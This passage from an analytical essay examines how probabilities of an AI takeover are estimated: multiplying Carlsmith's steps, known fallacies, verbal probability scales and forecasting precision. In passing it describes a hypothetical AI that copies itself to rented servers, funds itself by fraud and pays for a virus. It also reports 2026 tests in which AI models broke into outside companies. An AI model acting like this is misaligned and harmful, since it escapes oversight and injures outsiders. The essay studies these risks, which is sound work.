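The first five steps together amount to a takeover in the sense of lasting control over humanity. Their probabilities multiply to 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. The sixth step is that losing power would be a catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as substantially a matter of ethics rather than forecasting.

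The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps, which multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. But they put the chance that $1 trillion of damage would lead to a permanent loss of human power at 5%, an eighth of his figure. Carlsmith reasoned that this much damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the end of human power, but that a world that had let things get that far would be in serious trouble. The two sides could therefore set aside how hard it is to build safe systems and argue about whether people would recover after a disaster. Thorstad disagrees with Carlsmith mainly about the third and fifth steps, where Thorstad's figures are 400 times and 80 times lower.

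### How the number of steps changes the answer

Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, while six steps at 60% each multiply to less than 5%. Few people could explain why a step like "strong incentives" deserves 80% instead of 60%, but using the higher number for all six steps makes the answer more than five times as large.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, thinks that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives misleadingly low numbers, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump had about a 2% chance of clearing them all, and he went on to win. One win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but using 50% for every hurdle was a mistake. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles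 is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. With chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the product would have been 14%.

People are also reluctant to call a step nearly certain. If a forecaster should give each of ten steps 97% but cautiously says 90%, the product falls from 74% to 35%, even though the two answers sound similar. A catastrophe can also happen without one of the listed steps. For example, a company might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in Carlsmith's second step. He therefore described his product as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

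Some of the answers in the table fit Yudkowsky's complaint. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, and he raised the fallacy as a worry about the method. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, about five times the 0.2% their answers multiply to. This is weaker evidence, because the 0.2% is the product of six medians, and the median forecaster may differ from one step to the next. Even forecasters who each multiplied correctly could produce a gap like this.

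Carlsmith checked his estimate with a shorter version of his argument. Its three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also multiply to about 5%. He admitted that this was a poor check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also made the fair point that someone who makes a single overall guess, without listing the steps a takeover requires, may overlook one.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, divides the question into four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail.

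If each of the four routes to survival has a 60% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.6⁴, or 13%. It rises to 66% if each route has a 90% chance of failing, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 10% chance. Cappelen and colleagues write that an optimist who uses 10% thinks survival 6,561 times more likely than a pessimist who uses 90% does. But 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99% and the pessimist's is 34%, a ratio of about three.

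The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, because several things must all happen before the disaster does. But Carlsmith asks readers how likely a series of bad developments is, while Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely a rescue is, and a sceptical reader may give low probabilities to both. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes its approach as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for what might save it. A critic can object that this assumption needs its own argument, since it isn't obvious that extremely powerful systems would come into destructive conflict with people.

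Cappelen and colleagues use their method to argue that the risk is at least 5%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that science or a ban stops AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep the total risk below 5%, an optimist must then be more than 75% sure that good goals or good monitoring will save us if AI does become that powerful. This is a useful consistency check, but an optimist who is 90% sure passes it with a total risk of 2%. Their figures also describe a different event from Carlsmith's. They cover the next few thousand years, include misuse by terrorists, and leave out futures in which AI systems rule but people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, so some takeovers would count as survival.

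The AI forecaster Eli Lifland, another critic of Carlsmith, argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the report should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it could avoid one. He compares this with an objection from Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky founded and thinks that several things must all go right for humanity to survive. If there are four, each with a 60% chance, multiplying them gives a 13% chance of survival and an 87% chance of disaster. Cappelen and colleagues instead multiply the chances that each route to survival fails, so four chances of 60% give a 13% chance of disaster.

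Before multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps, an analyst has to decide whether humanity needs only one of its safeguards to work or all of them. The answer depends on the safeguard. One successful worldwide ban might be enough by itself, while a method for building safe systems would help only if every company capable of building dangerous ones used it.

### Why detail can also raise the number

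People tend to give a scenario a lower probability when they split it into steps, but adding detail can lead them to give it a higher one. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, though both events together cannot be more likely than the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and people who make it about a single event hold incoherent probabilities.

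The same effect can come from a story in which an AI system copies itself to rented servers, earns money by fraud and pays a laboratory to make a virus. Each detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true. Someone convinced by the story may then give "AI kills everyone" a higher probability than they would have without it. The increase may be justified if the story alerted them to a danger they had missed, but feeling convinced isn't evidence that it did.

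Listing different ways for something to happen also raises people's estimates. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this with what they called support theory. In one of their experiments, published in 1994, people estimated on average that 58% of deaths are due to natural causes. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%. A forecaster who adds up the chances of a takeover by cyberattack, by persuasion, by robots and by economic dependence may get a larger total than one who considers takeovers as a whole. Without lying, a forecaster can deliberately raise the number by listing many routes or lower it by dividing one route into many steps.

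### Distributions and decimal places

*Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay posted on an online forum in 2022 under the name Froolow, tries to deal with the uncertainty in each step by replacing single values with distributions. For a step that Carlsmith puts at 40%, a distribution might give some weight to 10%, some to 40% and some to 80%. A computer picks a value for each step at random according to these weights, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The essay's headline estimate of the risk is 1.6%, far below what most of its readers expected.

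Using distributions instead of single estimates doesn't by itself lower a scenario's average probability. Suppose a scenario has two steps, and the right probability for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. Picking the two values independently gives a product of 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, equally often. These products also average 25%, but three of the four are below that average. If the steps are connected, so that both probabilities are 10% or both are 90%, the average rises to 41%.

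The low headline therefore depends on the essay's use of a geometric mean, which multiplies values and takes a root, instead of an arithmetic mean, which adds them and divides. Critics argued that the arithmetic mean was the right one. Suppose you think the risk of a takeover is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%. The arithmetic mean is 10.1%, and the geometric mean is 2%. If there were 1,000 worlds, half with each level of risk, about 100 takeovers would happen in the first 500 and one in the other 500, or 101 in total. Someone betting on a takeover should therefore use 10.1%. A geometric mean can be useful for combining forecasts from different people, but it is the wrong way to average one person's uncertainty about a single risk. The essay's distributions do clearly show that an average of 10% can come mostly from a minority of very dangerous possibilities.

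Multiplication also produces more decimal places than the inputs justify. The title of another essay is *My P(doom) is 2.76%*. Changing one step from 40% to 40.15% would be enough to turn 2.76% into 2.77%, so a forecaster would need to know that step to within about 0.15 percentage points to tell the two results apart. Carlsmith rounded each of his six steps to the nearest 5%. Values that would round to the same six figures give products anywhere from 3.9% to 6.6%, so rounding alone could change even the first digit of his 5.1%. He reported "~5%", which is about as much precision as his inputs could support.

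### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the chance that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound,

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. You think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. The second half of the formula is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Your estimate should be about a thousand times higher than the report's, almost entirely because the report might be wrong.

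A one in 1,000 chance of error is too low for most reports. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also discuss a safety study for a particle accelerator in New York, which put the risk that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the accelerator had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a mistake. The study had treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The estimated risk was still tiny after the correction.

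Ord and colleagues note that their correction hardly matters for a risk of around 10%, which it might change to 10.001%. That assumes the argument is nearly as reliable as the physics. Carlsmith himself had doubts about whether "a very specific way things could go" would resemble the future at all. Suppose there is an even chance that his six steps are the wrong way to think about AI. If the risk in that case is 0.1%, the overall figure falls from 5% to about 2.5%, and if it is 30%, the overall figure rises to 17.5%. The formula doesn't determine which to use, because the chance of a takeover by some route that nobody has described is the same unknown that made the catch-all hypothesis so difficult.

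This correction changes extremely low estimates the most. Thorstad's six probabilities multiply to about one in 4.5 million. If his argument has a 99.9% chance of being sound, and Carlsmith's 5% would otherwise be right, the probability rises to about one in 20,000, more than 200 times Thorstad's estimate. He could reply that 5% is far too high a fallback, but to keep his estimate he would need to be nearly certain of that too.

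### The atomic bomb and the atmosphere

People who write about AI risk often say that the Manhattan Project physicists accepted a "three in a million" chance of setting the atmosphere on fire. The physicists did worry about this, and by 1942 they had asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. To answer, they compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) reports that even a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres would lose too much energy for the reaction to keep going, mainly because fast electrons would pass their energy to radiation. The calculation left a large safety margin, but that margin is a ratio between two amounts of energy, not a probability.

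The "three in a million" comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In the passage, which Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in one million, and that the calculation came out "slightly less". So in her account three in a million was Compton's limit, not the physicists' result. Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated Buck's story in 1975, and Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, replied that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere.

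Compton may still have believed the chance was a few in a million. According to Physics Today, nobody had yet measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse, so the early estimates rested on theory. If the calculation was sound, the chance was zero. But if Compton had thought there was one chance in 1,000 that it was badly wrong, and three in 1,000 that the air would burn if it was, the formula would have given him three in a million. There is no record of him reasoning this way, though, and the inputs would have been guesses about how often good physicists make mistakes.

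Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bomb, made such an error in 1954. It expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15. The designers understood the theory but had left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. If Los Alamos could make an error of that size about a bomb it had designed itself, one chance in 1,000 was probably too low an estimate for an error in the atmosphere calculation as well. The conclusion about the atmosphere was still right, and physicists have far better grounds for it than anyone has for a step in an AI takeover scenario.

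### Using the steps without trusting the total

Some researchers split the scenario into steps but don't multiply probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace how a failure might begin, spread, continue despite attempts to stop it and leave no way to recover. They say each transition needs its own evidence, and they decline to estimate a probability. This avoids false precision, but readers can't tell whether the researchers think the last transition has a chance of one in two or one in a million.

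Carlsmith's numbers at least let other people see where they disagree with him and how the total would change if he revised a figure. Someone who now considers his first two steps certain can keep the other four figures and get 9.9% instead of 5.1%. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 show that some systems will act against outsiders' interests when they pursue a task, which bears on the third and fourth steps. They are much weaker evidence about the fifth, where the superforecasters and Carlsmith differ most, because nobody has had to recover from a trillion-dollar attack by AI systems.

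However, the steps don't supply new evidence. Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth step is a credence just like a p(doom), so it also needs a prior and likelihoods. Multiplying it by the five other credences can show him that his opinions are inconsistent, but it can't make the product better grounded than the credences are.

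## Whether words can do the work of numbers

Carlsmith had to put a number on each of his six steps, and nobody can show that 40% was a better choice for the fifth than 30% or 50%. One response is to reason about the evidence in words instead of numbers. If that works, the critics' first premise is wrong, because Bayesian reasoning doesn't need numerical inputs. Their third premise, that a story about a takeover can't supply them, would then matter much less.

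### Reasoning without numbers

The mathematician George Pólya gave the example of Columbus's first voyage, when the crew cheered up whenever they saw birds. Sailors often see birds near land and seldom in the open ocean, so the crew could tell without a number that each bird made it more credible that land was close. In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), Pólya collected patterns of this type and showed that they agree with the rules of probability. A theory becomes more credible when a result it implies turns out to be true, and it gains more if the result would have been surprising without the theory. Pólya thought that such patterns determine the direction of a change in belief but not its size, which depends on what else the person knows.

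In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, evidence that is more likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false has a likelihood ratio above 1, so it raises the odds of the hypothesis, whatever they were to begin with. A person with no numbers can still use the theorem as long as they can say which of the two likelihoods is bigger, so the critics' first premise is too strong as it stands.

This person can't conclude that the hypothesis is now more likely than not. The positive mammogram left cancer improbable, and a single bird may leave land improbable too. Evidence makes a hypothesis more likely than not only if the likelihood ratio is larger than the prior odds against it, and checking that requires a rough estimate of both. It is easy to skip this check and go from "break-ins are what we'd expect before a takeover" to "a takeover is probably coming".

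We can rank some probabilities without evidence. A takeover by 2050 is at least as likely as a takeover by 2030, and extinction caused by a takeover can't be likelier than a takeover. Words are also enough when there are only two pieces of evidence. If a break-in raises someone's estimate and a strict new safety law lowers it, they only have to judge which is stronger evidence. With ten pieces, some for and some against, they have to add up the strengths somehow.

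Forecasters can even disagree about whether evidence makes a takeover more or less likely. Ana and Ben, who agreed on every fact about the break-ins, arrived at likelihood ratios of 3 and 0.92. Without numbers, Ana would have called the break-ins bad news and Ben would have called them uninformative. They would have struggled to discover that they disagreed only about how humanity was likely to avoid a takeover.

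The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that many probabilities have no numerical value and that people can't always even rank them. He gave the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes thought a reasonable walker might be unable to say whether rain was more likely than not, less likely than not, or as likely as not.

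De Finetti, who also defined probabilities as betting prices, disagreed. In 1931 he assumed that a person can always say which of two events is more likely, or that they are equally likely, and he looked for the rules that such rankings should obey. Under the main rule, anyone who thinks Ann is more likely to win a race than Bob must also think that "Ann or Carl wins" is more likely than "Bob or Carl wins". De Finetti asked whether rules like this guarantee that some set of probabilities fits the ranking. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed that they don't, by constructing a ranking of five outcomes and their combinations that obeys the rules but fits no probabilities.

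A ranking produces numbers if it includes a fine enough standard of comparison, such as tosses of a fair coin. The American mathematician Bernard Koopman showed in 1940 that this works, up to a point, even for someone who shares Keynes's doubts. Suppose a woman declines to give a probability for a takeover by 2051, but thinks it less likely than three heads in a row and more likely than seven. She has put it between 0.8% and 12.5%. If she can't decide whether it is more or less likely than four, five or six heads, she is in the position of Keynes's walker, but other people can still see the limits of her uncertainty. To avoid numbers completely, she would have to refuse the comparison with coins as well.

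### Words for the strength of evidence

Statisticians have tried to combine the advantages of words and numbers by assigning words to ranges of numbers. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, graded the strength of evidence in *Theory of Probability* (1939), and Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery proposed a revised scale in 1995. Britain's Forensic Science Service, which closed in 2012, used its own scale to tell juries how well a trace from a crime scene matched a suspect. The three scales have different words for the same likelihood ratio.

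| Likelihood ratio | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Forensic Science Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | substantial | positive | limited |
| 50 | very strong | strong | moderate |
| 500 | decisive | very strong | moderately strong |

"Very strong" evidence begins at a Bayes factor of about 32 on Jeffreys's scale, 150 on Kass and Raftery's, and 10,000 on the Forensic Science Service's. A reader who doesn't know which scale the writer used learns very little from the phrase.

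These grades also describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the hypothesis. On Jeffreys's scale, a ratio of 50 would be very strong evidence for a takeover, yet it would raise a probability of 0.1% to only about 5%. A newspaper that reported "very strong evidence of a coming AI takeover" would be using the scale correctly, but nearly all its readers would think a takeover was likely.

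### The shoe prints in R v T

In an English murder case, an expert used words in place of a number that nobody disclosed. Marks at the scene matched a pair of Nike trainers from the house of the defendant, whom the courts call T. The expert, Mr Ryder of the Forensic Science Service, testified that there was "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the view that T's trainers had made the marks. The jury convicted T, partly because of the match.

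David Kaye's *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part I)* (2012) sets out the calculation behind that phrase. About 20% of the shoes in the laboratory's database had the same sole pattern. Only 3% of shoes with that pattern were size 11, but Ryder raised this to 10% because marks don't show size exactly. He estimated that half of such shoes would be as worn as T's, and he thought the damage to the shoes added nothing. If some other shoe had made the marks, the chance of such a match was therefore 1/5 × 1/10 × 1/2, or 1 in 100. If T's shoe had made them, a match was nearly certain, so the likelihood ratio was about 100. On the laboratory's scale, any ratio from 10 to 100 was "moderate". Ryder wrote three reports and testified without mentioning any of these figures.

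Ryder's wording depended on a guess. If he had estimated that 45% of shoes were similarly worn, instead of 50%, the ratio would have been 111, and he would have told the jury that the support was "moderately strong".

It depended even more on the choice of data. *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) reports that Ryder said under cross-examination that Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with this sole over ten years, about 3% of them in size 11, and that shops had sold about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in the last seven. Taken at face value, those figures mean that only about 1 sports shoe in 13,000 had the right pattern and size, compared with 1 in 50 by the figures in Ryder's calculation. Using the distribution and sales figures instead would raise the match from "moderate" to "very strong" evidence.

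In 2010 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. The judges objected that Ryder had hidden his method from the jury. They also thought his data too thin for any calculation, because the laboratory's database held 8,122 shoes and people in Britain buy about 42 million pairs a year. They said that formulas applied to such data produced only a "verisimilitude of mathematical probability", and that experts should not use likelihood ratios except for DNA and perhaps other fields with firm statistics. A shoe examiner could say that the defendant's shoe "could have made" the mark or, if the mark was unusual, give a firmer opinion based on experience rather than a formula.

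Redmayne and colleagues, who include a statistician and a forensic scientist, welcomed the demand for openness but rejected the remedy. "Could have made" is true of every shoe that fits the mark, and jurors may well hear it as "probably did". They compared the phrase to telling a jury that the accused could be the man a witness saw running away, because both have two legs. In the trial of Barry George for the murder of the television presenter Jill Dando, the prosecution relied on a particle of gunshot residue from his pocket. It later emerged that he was as likely to have such a particle there if he hadn't fired the gun as if he had. The ratio was 1, so the particle was worthless as evidence, although it "could have come" from the gun.

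They also argued that data need only be good enough for the conclusion drawn from them. The laboratory's 8,122 shoes came from suspects, who may not buy the same trainers as the general public, so this small database may have been the better comparison. Because Ryder had broken his judgement into parts, a second expert could check each one. Berger, Buckleton and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence evaluation*, feared that courts would read the ruling as an attack on logical reasoning about evidence in every branch of forensic science. In the second part of his essay, Kaye wrote that it is hard to see how an expert who doesn't know enough to estimate the likelihood ratio can know enough to say whose shoe it was.

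The Court of Appeal soon softened its position. In R v South (2011), it let an expert give the "verbal equivalent" of an uncertain ratio as long as he didn't call it scientific, according to Kaye's *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012). The judges were right that the data were thin, but banning the figures only made that weakness harder for a jury to see. A forecaster who replaces "10%" with "a serious risk" because the 10% has no basis also makes the weakness of the estimate harder to see. The critics can accept this without giving up their third premise, because words can't supply the missing inputs either.

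### What readers think the words mean

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office that produced the estimate, later recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the State Department's head of policy planning asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and the official was shocked, because he and his staff had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He was most disturbed that people who had worked on the text together had failed to communicate with each other.

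Kent drew up a chart to fix the meanings. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6, and "probable" 75%, give or take about 12. "Chances about even" was the middle grade, followed by "probably not" at 30%, give or take 10, and "almost certainly not" at 7%, give or take 5. He had begun with eleven grades but cut them to five because he thought the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. He wanted to reserve "possible", without an adjective, for things analysts couldn't give odds for. Colleagues he called "poets" resisted, and he gave up on getting an agreed vocabulary. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed what such terms meant and found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on the rest.

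Publishing a chart doesn't solve the problem, because readers don't look at it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, defines "likely" as more than 66%, "unlikely" as less than 33% and "very unlikely" as less than 10%. But the public's average reading of "very unlikely" was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). The figure comes from the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues, who later surveyed more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, as Verma, Howgego and Padma reported. Respondents across these countries read the terms as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to each term, readers came closer to the intended meaning.

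Words can also give readers impressions that the writer doesn't intend. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared "unlikely" with "there is a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In the first, people took both phrases to mean a chance of 15% to 19% on average. But 53% thought that a scientist who called an outcome "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, against 26% for "a small probability". People also completed sentences containing "unlikely" with reasons why the event wouldn't happen, while many who read "a small probability" gave reasons why it would. So "an AI takeover is unlikely" and "there is a small probability of an AI takeover" could express the same credence but leave readers with different ideas about whether experts agree.

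### What rounding to words costs

Kent's opponents made the serious argument that world politics is too complicated for a difference between 60% and 70% to mean anything. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers gave percentages for events such as a North Korean nuclear test.

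The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then rounded every forecast to the middle of the range that a verbal category would cover and recalculated the scores. With three categories, like the "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence of American intelligence reports, a forecast of 80% becomes 83.3%.

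| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7, with the ranges US intelligence now uses | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| 7, equal in width | 1.9% worse | 40.4% worse |
| 3 | 11.8% worse | 236% worse |
| 2 | 31.4% worse | 562% worse |

For the average forecaster, rounding to seven well-chosen categories loses almost no accuracy, which gives some support to people who prefer words to numbers. The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their scores were close to zero. Someone who says 2% about an event that never happens scores 0.0004. Rounding to three categories changes the forecast to 16.7% and the score to 0.028, about 70 times worse. Typical losses were also smaller than these averages. For the median question, rounding to two categories made the superforecasters' scores 142% worse.

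Most takeover estimates are below 15%, the range where rounding hurt the best forecasters most. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all forecasts between 0 and 14% to the middle of that range, superforecasters' scores got 86% worse on average, compared with 2% for forecasts near 50%. Across all forecasters, rounding these low forecasts made scores 3.4% worse on average, but slightly better on the median question. Apparently, many people who forecast 1% don't know more than people who forecast 7%. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that false precision can be a real concern, but that using verbal categories discards the judgements of the most accurate forecasters.

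Forecasts in words probably lose more accuracy than these figures show, because the rounding assumes that every reader knows the range a word covers and takes its middle, which Kent's colleagues didn't do. But people made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data can't show how precision affects forecasts over several years. Their results refute the claim that nobody can usefully distinguish 60% from 70% in a complicated world, but they don't settle whether anyone can distinguish 1% from 7% for an AI takeover.

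### Ratings, optimists and panels

AI companies use verbal grades too. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might act against people's interests on its own as "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic rated the risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low" after models had broken into outside companies during tests, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it kept the rating at "low rather than very low" and said the change from "very low" reflected its increased uncertainty.

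The ratings let readers put risks in order. Anthropic said three times in a year that it thought the risk was rising, but the ratings don't show by how much. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a document about two newer models because the summary called the risk "low" and the main text called it "very low". Readers can't tell how much this mistake mattered. It was serious if the two grades stand for risks that differ by a factor of ten, but hardly mattered if they stand for 1% and 2%.

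The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report defines risk as expected harm, meaning the harm that models could do weighted by how likely it is, after allowing for safeguards. The report covers only the models that existed at the time. So a grade of "low" doesn't contradict Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, which is for the next ten years and includes models not yet built.

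According to Mowshowitz, the report splits the risk into parts and multiplies them, much as Carlsmith did, but rates the parts in words. For instance, it rates one type of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" to exist, and safeguards "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if it does. Such ratings are hard to multiply. If "very unlikely" had the IPCC's meaning, it could stand for 9% or 0.01%. Halving each to allow for the safeguards gives 4.5% or 0.005%, and people would probably not describe both with the same phrase.

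Mowshowitz also points out that the report's claims add up to "very low", and that Anthropic chose "low" to allow for the chance that it was wrong. This may be reasonable, since Ord and colleagues showed that even a small chance that an argument is flawed can matter more than the very low probability it produces. But a reader can't tell from a single word whether the risk itself went up or the company became less sure of its argument.

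Anthropic had earlier given a separate rating of "very low" to the risk of a catastrophe caused by its models automating research. In May 2026 METR, a testing organisation, concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this rating. METR could criticise the reasoning without a number, but neither side had to say how large a risk would have proved Anthropic wrong.

Numbers can be as unclear as words when people disagree about how to describe them. Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic. They think that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, that policymakers turn those numbers back into vague fears, and that everyone should drop the pretence. Khan's 15% would also be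 hard to describe in Kent's vocabulary, because it falls in the gap between "almost certainly not" and "probably not".

Khan's case also gives a reason to use numbers, though. If she had only said that she was an optimist, Narayanan and Kapoor would have taken her for an ally. Her number, whether or not it was well founded, showed them that she thought the danger was a thousand times greater than they would expect an optimist to think.

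The Forecasting Research Institute made a different mistake with the LEAP panel. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-winning novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute then asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that each scenario came closest to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

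A predicted vote share is different from a probability. A pollster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win. In the same way, an expert who felt certain that reality would look moderate but that 23% of the panel would call it rapid would have answered 23%. Critics, including titotal, pointed this out, and the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid description. The percentage stayed the same, so readers could not have learned from the number alone that its stated meaning had changed.

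### Numbers that come from numbers

Yudkowsky is a committed Bayesian who has long warned about AI, but his essay *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* advises against making up probabilities in most cases. "Numbers should come from numbers", he writes, meaning that people shouldn't use a non-numerical procedure to produce something that looks like a measurement. He compares this to catching a ball. A player who tried to calculate a probability for every landing spot would drop it, because the brain has better methods that don't use words or figures. The laws of probability still apply to the player, in that inconsistent bets on the ball would lose money. Cold Takes' *The Bayesian Mindset* makes the related point that the theorems behind Bayesian decision theory require people to act as if they had probabilities, but not to write them down.

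Yudkowsky mainly criticizes a calculation much like the one Ord and colleagues used for arguments that might be wrong. A conference speaker estimated at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, contained an error and, if it did, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world. Yudkowsky would have accepted the argument that the safety case might be wrong, but he objected to the authority that the figures gave it. The figures also made it seem that a better physics paper could lower the risk, although the speaker could have applied the same 1 in 1,000 to any paper. He thought people should discuss the general rule of banning experiments that nobody can prove safe, because they would then remember more past cases and more of its drawbacks.

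Yudkowsky thinks turning a feeling into a number is sometimes useful because it can reveal a contradiction, such as the conjunction fallacy. He admits to one himself. He doesn't think he could make a million statements as safe as "the Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. Yet a machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the Collider does. He doesn't know how to fix the inconsistency and refuses to hide it by adjusting a number.

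Yudkowsky's rule is too strict for the tournament forecasters. Most of them produced their percentages by judgement, yet rounding those percentages made them less accurate. But these forecasters had a stream of questions that closed within months and showed them how well they were doing. A person estimating the chance of a takeover has no such feedback, so Yudkowsky's warning fully applies to a p(doom) of 12%. However, the ball player's instincts are good because of thousands of earlier catches. Nobody has practised avoiding AI takeovers, so there is little reason to trust a wordless feeling about them more than a made-up figure.

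Leaving out the number doesn't remove the judgement behind it. A minister who hears that a takeover is "a serious possibility" will still act on some idea of how likely that is, perhaps 5% or perhaps 50%, and the adviser won't know which. This is why Yudkowsky's "maybe" and "probably" work better in an essay than in advice to a government. If the adviser can defend only a comparison, the honest course is to give the comparison, for example that the risk is higher than last year, or that a takeover is less likely than three coin tosses all landing heads. An adviser who chooses "a serious possibility" because the evidence doesn't separate 1% from 20% could say so, and the minister would learn both the estimate and how little evidence supports it.

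## Ranges of probability in place of a single number

An adviser who can't distinguish a 1% risk of a takeover from a 20% one could tell the minister that the risk is "between 1% and 20%". Some philosophers and statisticians think a range can fully describe a person's belief, without any best guess within it. They call this imprecise probability. It keeps Bayes' theorem but uses a set of priors where the critics ask for a numerical prior.

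### Updating a set

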